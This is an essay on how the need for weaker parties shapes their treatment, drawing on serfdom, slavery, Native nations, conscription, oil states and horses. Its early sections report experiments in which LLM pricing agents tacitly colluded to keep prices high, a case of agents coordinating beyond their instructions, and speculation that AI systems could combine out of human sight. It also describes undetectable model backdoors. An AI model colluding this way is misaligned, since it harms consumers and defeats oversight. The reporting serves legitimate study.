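Prices rose above the competitive level within those 300 rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a price below the competitor's would usually sell more. Both led to high prices, but with the first version the sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. A shopkeeper could choose that wording with no thought of collusion. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude, and it answered that it would not.

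To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues replaced the notes in some rounds with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more, by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. So the notes do affect the price, but the effects are small, and fewer than 300 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars.

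The bakers' arithmetic suggests that making sellers less patient could make them compete. Fish and colleagues told the models that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and the models mentioned price wars more often in their notes. It isn't clear how much this counts against the theory, because a seller can prefer early profit and still have a δ far above one half. But it suggests that telling models earlier profit is better may not be enough to restore competition.

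The pattern has continued in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The models charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and earned a little under half of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. In 2025, the researchers had also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

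Other experiments gave the models more ways to cooperate. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the sellers chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between themselves. Fish and colleagues also point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models running simulated vending machines contacted each other to collude.

These are all simulated markets, most of them with two sellers, and GPT-4's results are weak evidence about a street with ten shops or customers who haggle. But firms are beginning to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods among the adopters. Researchers are looking for ways to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

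### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets communication. As Byrne and de Roos explain, it is generally legal for firms to arrive at the same high price by watching each other, but illegal to do so by talking about it. Authorities often uncover cartels by offering leniency to the first member who confesses. This doesn't work when two shopkeepers' pricing software has learned not to undercut, because the shopkeepers have nothing to confess and may not know what the software is doing.

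Recent laws and a federal lawsuit address pricing software that rivals share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using private data from all of them. In 2025 New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through such software. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm, meaning one with two or more users that draws on competitors' data, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law also forbids coercing anyone into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends.

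Neither law clearly covers two firms that separately tell a language model to maximize profit. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a prosecutor would probably still have to show an agreement, and the experiments suggest that models can keep prices high without one.

### Could AI systems combine more easily than people?

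In the pricing experiments, the models, like BP, relied on watching, signalling and retaliating. More capable AI systems might have better methods. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests several. They might inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise is honest, or redesign themselves so that others can check them easily. Two systems could also supervise the building of a third that both trust to act for them.

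If any of this worked, the threshold for tacit collusion would no longer matter. Bakers who hand their pricing to a machine that none of them can override could collude without being patient or threatening each other, whether there are two of them or a hundred. In the three-way duel, such a machine could enforce the pact against Red that Black and Gray couldn't trust each other to keep.

The supplement argues that people could not join such a deal because they could not design a trustworthy mind that the AI systems would accept, or tell a fair proposal from one meant to cheat them. The systems might still choose to protect people in their agreements.

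The writer Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that AI systems would coordinate so well. He draws on bargaining theory, in which even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, for two reasons that intelligence alone doesn't remove. The first is that each side knows things it can't prove without giving away an advantage. For example, if a company reveals the least it would accept, the other side will offer no more. The second is that a party may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises later.

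Assadi also doesn't think that inspection would solve them. Systems could show each other their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, but these networks are opaque even to themselves, so a rival could learn only a limited amount from them. He notes that people can scan each other's brains and still distrust each other. The systems could also build an agent together, which he calls a treaty bot, but one party could hide a flaw in it that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find.

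Cryptographers have found some support for this last worry. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a back door, a hidden way to change its answers, that no efficient test of those answers will reveal. For some simple kinds of network, even someone who could read all the weights would not find it.

Assadi's argument is strongest against systems like today's. It is weaker against the kind the supplement describes, which others have designed, or which have redesigned themselves, to be easy to check. Nobody knows whether a system could be both that transparent and highly capable. If it could, the most capable systems might make a deal to combine that neither people nor less capable systems could verify.

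Even if Assadi is right, rivalry among AI systems might not last, because collusion doesn't require perfect trust. BP and its rivals had all the problems he describes but still raised their margins using only public prices. AI systems that react within seconds, see each other's moves and deal with each other constantly would meet most of Ivaldi and colleagues' conditions for collusion. One exception is rapid innovation, which makes collusion harder because a rival that expects to leap ahead soon has less to lose from a fight. AI systems might therefore find collusion hardest while the technology is still improving quickly, unless they could make binding agreements.

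Some AI systems may never be rivals. If thousands of copies of one model pursue the same goal, the supplement counts them as a single AI, since they have nothing to compete for. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents meant to work separately had acted together the month before. Those agents had no competing interests to overcome, so a harder test would be whether agents still act together when each could gain by betraying the others.

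## Is being needed enough to be treated well?

The Black Death of 1347 to 1351 killed at least a third of Europe's people, and later outbreaks kept the population low for about a century. Lords had more land than people to work it. They were in the same position as the two landowners who both wanted the same worker, so the surviving peasants should have been able to ask for a great deal.

In much of western Europe, many peasants had been serfs, legally bound to a lord and unable to leave without his permission, but few still were by about 1500. East of the river Elbe, the peasants of Brandenburg, Pomerania, East Prussia and Poland had been among the freest in Europe, but over the next two centuries or so their lords tied them to the land and forced them to work on the lords' own fields. Historians call this the second serfdom. Lords in both regions were short of peasants, so the shortage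 alone can't explain why some peasants gained their freedom and others lost it.

### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar suggested that workers may lose their freedom because they are scarce. Suppose land is so plentiful that any family can farm a good plot and grow 100 units of grain on it. Nobody will work for less than 100, so an employer who hires a worker has nothing left over. Even if the government gives all the land to a few landowners, they will bid against each other for workers until the wage is close to 100. The landowners can live without working only if the peasants lose the right to move, because that ends the bidding.

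Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work, but never all three. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and few people there lived off rent. Russia had free land and a landowning class, and its peasants became serfs.

From the late fifteenth century, the Russian state needed a large army and could not pay for it out of taxes, so it gave soldiers land to support them. The land was worth little without peasants. Great lords lured peasants away from the soldiers with privileges and protection, and many others left for the better soil that Russia conquered along the Volga. The great lords wanted peasants to be free to move because they could usually offer them more than the lesser landholders could, while the lesser landholders wanted the state to stop peasants from leaving. Then Ivan the Terrible and the civil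 wars after him weakened the great lords. In 1610 and 1611, when the leaders of the gentry's militia negotiated to put a Polish prince on the Russian throne, they demanded that the treaty forbid peasants to move. Peasants had been free in 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

Domar admitted that free land is neither necessary for serfdom nor enough to cause it. The government also has to side with the landowners, and he couldn't predict when it would. His hypothesis failed for England after the Black Death. He suggested that the English landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their tenants would have welcomed peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few would have wanted theirs to stay.

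### Which side was stronger

Historians had used the shortage of peasants to explain both outcomes. M. M. Postan argued that English lords had to compete for tenants and so gave up their control over them. Others argued that eastern lords tightened their control because they needed to keep the tenants they still had. Robert Brenner, in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), replied that each account describes what one side wanted. He argued that supply and demand could not determine which side prevailed, and that the outcome depended on force.

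English lords tried to keep their peasants from leaving. They charged unaffordable fees for permission to go, and new laws limited wages. These efforts had failed by 1400, and over the following century peasants ended serfdom by revolting and fleeing. In Catalonia, the assembly of lords, clergy and leading townsmen passed laws against peasants' movement, and the peasants raised armies. The fighting ended in 1486 with a settlement that gave the peasants personal freedom, permanent rights to their farms at fixed dues, and the abandoned farms they had taken over since the plague.

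Brenner thought western peasants won because they were better organized. In western Germany, villagers had to agree on how to use common land and when to graze animals on the harvested fields. This got them used to acting together, and village by village they won written charters, fixed rents and the right to elect their own magistrates. In the east, lords had planned many villages for colonists. Farms lay in large separate strips, there was little common land, and the headman had usually started out as the lord's agent. Brenner noted that an eastern village tended to have a single lord, while many western villages were divided between two or more, which gave the peasants more room to manoeuvre.

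One eastern region, East Prussia, joined the German peasant revolts of 1525. The rising there centred on an area where colonists had not displaced the old peasant communities and where the local nobles had only recently established themselves. This fits Brenner's explanation, but it is only one case, and the revolt failed, as most of the others did.

The replies to Brenner filled a book. Heide Wunder, a historian of Germany, disputed the contrast between the two kinds of village and argued that eastern peasants had working communities of their own. Postan and John Hatcher answered that they had never treated population as the only cause. The French historian Guy Bois thought Brenner had separated the conflict between lords and peasants from the economic conditions behind it. Brenner defended his view in *The Agrarian Roots of European Capitalism* (1982). Wunder's objection is the most damaging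 to his account of why eastern peasants lost, but the opposite outcomes still need an explanation.

### When a shortage makes force pay

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which the same labor shortage can lead to more force or less. An employer first spends money on "guns", their term for means of coercion that also include guards, friendly judges and confiscated identity papers. The employer then offers a contract that pays the worker if the harvest succeeds. A worker who refuses is subjected to the force and then escapes to whatever other work there is. The threat makes the worker willing to accept a worse offer, as with the landowners who threatened to burn down the worker's house.

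Suppose the guns let the employer pay 10 less for each successful harvest. The employer saves 9 on average if the worker tries hard enough to succeed nine times out of ten, but only 5 if the worker succeeds five times out of ten. Force is therefore worth more to employers who want more effort.

In this model, a shortage of workers reduces the harvest and so raises the price of grain, which makes effort more valuable and leads employers to use more force. But it also raises wages elsewhere. A worker with better alternatives costs more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves less in wages. The wider the gap between the value of a harvest and what a worker could earn by escaping, the more force employers use. If a harvest is worth 100 and an escaped worker can earn 40, the gap is 60. Suppose a plague raises the value of the harvest to 130. If an escaped worker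 can now earn 50, the gap widens to 80 and employers use more force. If an escaped worker can now earn 90, the gap shrinks to 40 and they use less.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky thought this might explain why eastern and western Europe differed. Western demand kept the price of eastern grain up, and the east had few towns where a runaway could find work. Brenner had already questioned how much towns mattered. They rarely held more than a tenth of the population even in the west, their guilds kept newcomers out of many trades, and few runaways had the money or skill to set up on their own. But some runaways could go to farms instead, because the plague had emptied many whose owners wanted tenants.

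In the landowner example, the worker's wage rose with the value of the crop. In this model, a worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer uses more force. The results differ because employers in this model do not compete for workers, so being more useful only gives an employer more reason to stop the worker from leaving.

Escaping is also worth less if the runaway is likely to end up with another employer who uses force. Suppose the force used by each such employer lowers a worker's welfare by 10. If runaways have an even chance of being caught by another one, the force lowers the value of escaping by 10. If the chance is nine in ten, it lowers it by 90, because they will probably be caught many times before they reach an employer who doesn't use force.

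Klein and Ogilvie (2017, *Was Domar Right?*) tested these ideas on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a tax register from 1757. Villages with more land per worker owed their lords more forced labour. The effect was modest, though larger when the study included the work of the peasants' animals. Bohemian towns were too weak to offer serfs much of an alternative, and the crown forbade lords to compete for serfs by, for example, demanding less labour. The study compares villages in a country where the lords had already won, so it can't show why they won there and lost in England.

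### Fines for hiring a neighbour's worker

After the American Civil War, Southern planters had to compete for workers they had once owned, and they complained that their neighbours were "enticing" workers away. Southern states made it a crime to hire someone already under contract to another employer. These laws descended from England's Statute of Labourers of 1351, which Parliament passed in response to the shortage of workers after the Black Death.

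In 1885, William Tarpley hired Dan Ellington, a farm labourer in Alabama who had left another employer before his contract ended. Tarpley said he hadn't known about the contract, but the state's highest court held that this was no defence. In North Carolina in 1911, John Bridges, a Black worker, quit after a dispute over wages. His former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

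In *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, Naidu (2010) estimated how the laws affected Black workers. He expected the size of these fines to matter because white planters used the laws against each other and could afford to pay. Black workers could rarely pay either $100 or $1,000, and officials enforced the laws against them selectively.

Naidu studied the work histories of 172 Black farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, between 1890 and 1937. Most sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for a share of the crop, had yearly contracts, so the law covered them. Casual day labourers had no yearly contracts and could still leave. When Arkansas raised the fine, sharecroppers moved less often than other farmers with similar histories. Doubling the average fine from $126 to $252 cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 to 12 percent. The article's abstract gives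 a much larger effect, 12 percent fewer moves for a fine only 10 percent higher, which doesn't match these estimates. Higher fines also made sharecroppers less likely to become owners or fixed-rent tenants.

The effect on pay was small. Comparing Southern states over time, Naidu found that a 10 percent higher fine lowered daily farm wages by between 0.11 and 0.17 percent, so doubling the fine would lower them by about 1 percent. Sharecroppers probably lost more, because these are the wages of day labourers, both Black and white. In the 1940 census, pay also rose less with age for Black farm workers who had spent their working lives under higher fines, as Naidu expected if they had received fewer offers of better jobs.

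Arkansas changed its fine only twice in those years, and states may have raised fines for reasons that also affected wages. Naidu's wage results held up when he allowed for the price of cotton and when he left out the years after each state adopted a poll tax. He and Noam Yuchtman found that when business was good, British employers had more workers prosecuted for leaving. Until 1875, it was a crime for workers to break an employment contract, according to *Between Free and Forced Labor*, an article from the economics research institute INET. These prosecutions are good evidence that greater need for workers can lead to more force, because they rose and fell with demand while the law stayed the same.

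### What serfs and slaves could still get

Force rarely removed all of a needed person's bargaining power. Domar noted that custom and the fear of losing serfs, many of whom ran away, restrained Russian lords. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie found that Southern planters tried to keep workers by offering credit, medical care, help with legal fees and protection from violence. Much of that protection was valuable only because the law did not protect Black Southerners.

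Enslaved people bargained too. In *Many Thousands Gone* (1998), the historian Ira Berlin described American slavery as a relationship that both sides kept renegotiating, though on very unequal terms. Enslaved people worked slowly, broke tools or hid in the woods, and some won garden plots or time to work for themselves. When British colonies could no longer count on buying new captives from Africa, planters had more reason to keep alive the people they already held. Jamaica, for instance, excused mothers of six living children from hard labour.

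Enslaved people had the most leverage when owners needed work that force could not easily extract. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that pain can make people dig or cut faster but is bad at making them careful, because frightened workers do delicate work badly and can easily spoil it. Owners who needed careful work therefore had to offer rewards, sometimes including freedom. A weak party whose contribution depends on willing effort is harder to exploit than one whose work an overseer can count.

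These concessions show that being needed helped people somewhat even under slavery. But they were improvements only on what an owner could otherwise do, and they left people far below their baseline of never having been enslaved. Some economists have pointed out that slaves' incomes could be close to those of free labourers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, however, an employer who wants a lot of effort may use both high pay and a lot of force, so income is a poor guide to how well off slaves were.

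### Who gets to accept the offer

Slave buyers in the American South competed as hard as any employers, and slave prices reflected the value of what people would produce over their lifetimes, minus the cost of keeping them. But the bidding enriched the seller, because only the seller could accept an offer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that such sales made enslaved people worse off by moving them to more productive owners, who used more force. Similarly, buyers may bid a high price for a cow, but the farmer gets the money.

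The anti-enticement laws gave planters some of the same advantage. In a case that reached the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1923, a plantation company had hired a sharecropper named Dan Hutson away from two planters and paid them for the right to employ him. If the company had been free to hire him without paying them, it might have had to spend that money on a better offer to Hutson.

Being needed brings good treatment only if the weaker party can turn down one offer and take another. Catalan peasants won that right by fighting, and English peasants won it partly by leaving. The rivals must also be willing to break ranks. Planters were tempted to do so, as the bakers were, but a law that fined those who did helped keep them together, much as the crown's ban did for the lords of Bohemia. Where no authority enforced such a rule well, as in England after the plague, lords who badly needed tenants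 had good reason to take in their neighbours' runaways.

The Southern laws never blocked every way for Black workers to leave either. Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration* describes how Western railways, Louisiana sugar farmers and Appalachian coal mines sent agents to recruit them. Southern states charged these agents licence fees to discourage recruiting, but distant employers had little interest in helping local planters keep their workers.

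## What happened to weak parties when rivals stopped needing them?

Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, so Southern planters no longer needed most of the Black workers they had once tried to keep. Alston and Ferrie argued that planters dropped favours such as credit and medical care as the machines arrived, and many workers lost their homes along with their jobs. If powerful people treat weaker people well only because they need them, the good treatment should stop wherever the need ends.

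### Native nations between France and Britain

In the first half of the eighteenth century, France and Britain both wanted the trade and military help of the Native nations around the Great Lakes, among them the Odawa, Ojibwe, Potawatomi and Miami. France needed them more. In 1750 it had about 55,000 colonists in Canada, compared with more than a million in the British colonies to the south, and it couldn't hold the region without Native warriors.

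In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how the French and the Native nations worked out customs that both could live with, often by misreading each other, because neither could force the other to obey. The nations called the French governor their father. To the French, a father gave orders, but in the nations' own families he gave presents and settled quarrels. The governor had to do the same to keep his allies. Some royal trading posts sold goods at a loss because a nation that disliked the prices could take its furs to the British. Few French farmers came, so the nations kept nearly all their land.

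The rivalry could also get people killed. In the 1740s, when war with Britain cut off French supplies, a Miami leader called Memeskia began trading with the British at Pickawillany, in what is now Ohio. In 1752 about 250 Odawa and Ojibwe warriors allied with France destroyed the town and killed him. He had changed trading partners as a worker might change employers, and the French side punished him for it. Five years later, warriors who had helped the French take Fort William Henry, in New York, carried smallpox home to the Great Lakes.

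The French may have treated the nations better partly because French traders wanted furs, while British settlers wanted land. In *From Borderlands to Borders*, Adelman and Aron (1999) compared several parts of North America and argued that relations with Native peoples also depended on whether a place was a borderland, which they defined as a contested zone between colonial domains. In a borderland, Native peoples could play one empire against another. They lost that advantage when the empires, and the nation-states that replaced them, agreed on borders.

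Britain still needed peace in the region after defeating France, so its treatment of Native nations afterward shows the effect of ending the rivalry alone. Britain conquered Canada in 1760, and France gave up its claims in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut presents to the nations and restricted gunpowder sales because he no longer had to outbid France. In 1763 the nations took eight British forts and besieged Detroit and Fort Pitt. British officers at Fort Pitt gave Native negotiators blankets from the smallpox hospital.

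The nations won much of what they wanted. Britain resumed the presents and relaxed its limits on trade, and the king forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Officials had planned that boundary before the fighting, but they acted sooner because of the war. The nations had lost a good deal when France withdrew, and they recovered part of it because Britain did not want to pay for a war in the interior.

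American independence then created a new rivalry, between Britain and the United States, which protected the nations less well. In 1783 Britain ceded the land south of the lakes to the United States without consulting its Native allies, although it kept its forts there and went on supplying the allies. In 1791 a confederacy of nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Three years later the Americans defeated the confederacy near a British fort, and the garrison shut its gates to the retreating warriors. Britain was still a rival of the United States, but it needed peace with the Americans more than it needed the nations. In 1795 the nations gave up most of Ohio.

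Britain needed its Native allies again in the War of 1812, when the Shawnee leader Tecumseh helped it capture Detroit. At the peace talks, British negotiators asked for a separate Native territory between the United States and Canada but later dropped the demand. The treaty promised the Native nations the rights they had held in 1811, but Britain did nothing to enforce the promise. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to keep almost all their warships off the Great Lakes. Britain kept giving its old allies yearly presents until 1858, partly in case of another war.

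American settlers wanted land and had little use for warriors or furs. Ohio had about 45,000 settlers in 1800 and 580,000 in 1820. In 1830 Congress authorized the president to move the eastern nations west of the Mississippi, and in 1838 militiamen marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas at gunpoint. Around 40 died on the way, most of them children.

After 1815, the rivalry between Britain and the United States and the need for Native allies ended at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change did more damage to the Native nations. Their loss of Ohio twenty years earlier, while Britain and the United States were still at odds, suggests that it was mostly the end of the need. The nations also held land that other people wanted, which was worse for them than merely being useless.

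Historians have objected to both accounts. In a reply to Adelman and Aron in the same journal, John Wunder and Pekka Hämäläinen argued that the two had attributed too much to European empires and too little to what Native peoples did. Hämäläinen later showed in *The Comanche Empire* (2008) that the Comanches dominated the southern plains for about a century through their own trade in horses and bison. Their power collapsed largely because drought and overhunting killed the bison.

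White had described the Great Lakes peoples as refugees whose societies had been shattered by war. Heidi Bohaker argued in 2006 that their kinship networks had survived. Michael McDonnell, in *Masters of Empire* (2015), argued that the Odawa around the straits of Mackinac were often strong enough to steer French policy. If he is right, the Odawa were more a rival than a third party, and their success owed more to their own strength than to the competition for their favour.

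Some of what the nations won has lasted even though rival powers no longer need them. In treaties of 1837 and 1842, the Ojibwe sold land in what are now Wisconsin, Michigan and Minnesota but kept the right to hunt, fish and gather on it. The government mainly wanted timber and copper, so it gave up little by agreeing. State officials ignored the right for most of a century and arrested people who used it. In 1983 a federal court upheld it, and the Supreme Court reached a similar decision for another Ojibwe band in 1999. By then no rival power was competing for the Ojibwe, but they had a written promise, lawyers, and courts that would enforce it. Their case counts against the claim that protection lasts only as long as the powerful need the people they protect.

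### Soldiers and their rights

Governments also competed for most of the twentieth century, and they needed millions of soldiers to do so. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) explains when this need arose and why it faded, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000.

Before railways, an army had to live mostly off the land it crossed. If it grew too large or stayed too long in one place, it starved. France was the first to make major use of railways in war, in Italy in 1859. Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each country's wartime army before and after that year and found that armies were about two million men larger afterward. The share of the population under arms rose by two percentage points, from an average of about 1.6 percent in the eighteenth century. The British army grew by more than 1,200 percent between the Napoleonic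 Wars and the First World War, while the navy, which did not depend on trains, grew by about 150 percent.

After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back almost to where it had been before 1859. The evidence linking the missiles to smaller armies is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link disappeared when the researchers left out the two world wars.

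Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789. Literacy, their stand-in for national feeling, was associated with larger armies only in countries that also had a lot of railway track. Many historians think the French Revolution created the mass army by teaching people to fight for their nation. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman's review of economic research on war, also treats the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as a turning point.

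States had mostly filled the ranks with the poor and let richer men buy their way out. As railways spread, larger armies led states to adopt conscription without such exemptions, and middle-class men had to serve too.

Some of these soldiers gained rights. In 1914 about 40 percent of British men could not vote. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. It took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years, which suggests that members of Parliament saw the vote partly as a reward for service. In the United States, campaigners for a voting age of 18 argued that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote, and they succeeded in 1971, during the Vietnam War.

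Britain's labourers and America's eighteen-year-olds have kept the vote, although Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States stopped in 1973. One reason is that political parties needed their support as soon as they could vote, so keeping the vote no longer depended on being useful in a war.

Taxes on the rich also rose with mass warfare, but they did not stay high. The top rate of American income tax was 7 percent in 1913, 77 percent in 1918 and 94 percent in 1944. Scheve and Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that voters accepted these rates because poorer men were risking their lives in the war while richer people often profited from it. The top rate was still 70 percent in 1980 but had fallen to 28 percent by 1988. The rivalry with the Soviet Union was still going on, so its end can't explain the fall. The smaller need for soldiers might explain it, but economic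 growth had also slowed in the 1970s, and many politicians blamed high taxes for the slowdown.

Other soldiers gained little, even while their governments needed them badly. The Soviet Union put about 34 million people in uniform during the Second World War. Collective farmers supplied much of the infantry, but until the 1970s they had no general right to the internal passport they needed to move to a city. In the United States, Black soldiers served in the same war, and Congress promised every veteran help with buying a home. The historian Ira Katznelson cites a 1947 survey of Mississippi cities, which found that two of the 3,229 loans guaranteed for veterans had gone to Black borrowers. Local banks and officials controlled the loans, and most Black Mississippians could not vote.

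Some medieval towns had also won privileges by giving kings military help against their lords. By the late seventeenth century, the French king had tamed his nobles and no longer needed town militias. In 1692 Louis XIV made the office of mayor a post he could sell. Many towns bought the office back, paying to keep their existing right to choose their mayors. The towns had no vote that Louis needed, so they had no new leverage to replace the old.

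### Governments that live on oil

A government that sells oil has much less need for people to work, trade and pay taxes. Kuwait's government switched from relying on taxes to relying on oil within a lifetime. Before oil, its ruler lived largely on customs duties and taxes on the pearl trade. When he raised taxes around 1909, several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain, and he had to coax them back. In 1938 the merchants set up an assembly that briefly took control of much of the government. Oil exports began in 1946, and according to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the ruling family could then pay the merchants to stay out of politics.

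Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether this happened generally, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). Countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and OECD membership. Oil exports on the scale of Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming takes many workers, and most of the money goes to private people rather than the state.

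Ross considered several reasons why oil might have this effect. Governments with oil can tax people less, so people may demand less say in government. They can also spend more on favours for supporters and on soldiers to put down opponents. When he accounted for the share of government revenue from personal and business taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Military spending explained about 6 percent, though the evidence for it was weak. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

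The effect was smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, a country of twenty million people that finds $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Norway and Britain had working elections before they found oil at sea, and the United States had them before oil was worth much. Their governments still needed votes after oil made them less dependent on taxpayers.

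Ross also reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Countries with oil may therefore be less democratic for some other lasting reason, such as their colonial history. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this argument in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and said that 45 of 53 states that relied on oil or minerals had benefited politically or been unaffected.

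Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries provided no evidence either way. Even in 1949, only four countries produced much oil, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments took over the oilfields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at about the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross agreed with Haber and Menaldo that many oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but noted that the rest of the world had moved further. They found the same break in the 1980s when they compared each country with its own past, which answers part of the objection to Ross's earlier work.

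The timing fits the idea that need matters, since oil changed politics once governments had the money. But scholars still disagree about oil's effect. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence against any general effect and large differences between regions. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares each country with an estimate of how it would have developed without oil, and finds that democracy was on average 8 percent lower after the peak of discoveries, though not in Gabon. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see better evidence for a narrower claim, that large oil wealth keeps existing authoritarian governments in power.

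Kuwait's government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but they have not become poor. They get free schools, free health care and, for most who work, a government job. But they have lost some of their power to insist on these benefits. Kuwait opened an elected parliament in 1963, two years after Iraq claimed the country and gave the ruling family a reason to want its subjects' loyalty. The parliament questioned and removed ministers for decades, long after the government had stopped needing taxes. But emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, each time for about five years, and again in 2024 for up to four years. A parliament can outlast the need that helped create it, but a government that does not depend on its people can close it more easily.

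In most of these countries, rulers had few serious competitors to begin with, so no rivalry ended. If oil did harm democracy there, it was because rulers came to need their people less.

### Horses after the tractor

American farmers, hauliers and armies competed to buy horses, which did nearly all the heavy pulling on farms and in cities. Around 1915, American farms had about 26 million horses and mules. Britain and France bought nearly a million animals in the United States for the First World War. The country used around 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of its harvested cropland, to grow feed for its horses and mules.

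By 1960 farms had about 3 million horses and mules. The number of tractors had risen from about 250,000 in 1920 to more than 4 million, and lorries and cars had replaced horses on the roads. Farmers bred fewer foals, worked the horses they had until they were old, and sold many for slaughter. From the 1920s, companies canned horse meat as pet food.

The number of horses fell because farmers stopped needing them. Farmers still competed as hard as ever, which sped up the decline, because a farmer who kept horses had to feed them from land that a neighbour with a tractor could use to grow crops for sale. The money bid for horses had always gone to their owners, and when the bidding stopped, the horses had no savings, votes or contracts to protect them.

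It is less clear that the horses themselves were worse off. Much of the fall in their numbers came from farmers breeding fewer foals, and the work had been hard. A horse that pulled city streetcars usually worked about five years before its owner sold it. Many working horses died early when they were no longer needed, but far fewer horses had to live that way afterward.

The United States now has between six and seven million horses. Most of them are for riding, racing and showing, or are simply pets.

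## Can the weak be protected by those who do not need them?

A riding horse still gives its owner something. A snail that lives in one Hawaiian valley gives people almost nothing, and it cannot vote, strike, run away to a better employer or hurt anyone. Yet some snails have a great deal of protection, while the animals people use most have very little. This would not happen if the powerful protected only those they need.

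### Gentle usage or justice

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume thought that very weak creatures could hope for kindness but had no claim to justice. By justice he mainly meant rules about property and promises. He argued that people keep these rules because they are useful. If everyone had more than enough, nobody would bother to own anything. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them.

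Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. We would be bound "by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage" to them. But they could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. He thought this was plainly the position of animals.

He added two human cases. Europeans had felt so superior to American Indians that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off justice and even humanity. Men in many nations had kept women in something like slavery, and were strong enough to continue if they stayed united. He thought women usually escaped the worst of it because they could charm individual men into breaking with the others.

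His test is leverage rather than usefulness. Oxen are very useful, but they can't make people regret mistreating them. The philosopher David Gauthier took a similar view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Animals fall outside that morality, and so do people born with disabilities so severe that they have nothing to bargain with.

Allen Buchanan attacked this kind of theory in a 1990 article, *Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice*. He thought it obviously wrong to say that a severely disabled person who can neither contribute nor retaliate has no rights. He also pointed out that people's ability to contribute depends on how their society organizes work. Someone who can't learn to read might be a valued farmhand in one society and unemployable in another. Choosing the second arrangement can wrong that person,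 but a theory that covers only those who can already contribute can't account for that wrong. Buchanan preferred to base rights on features of the individuals themselves, such as their needs.

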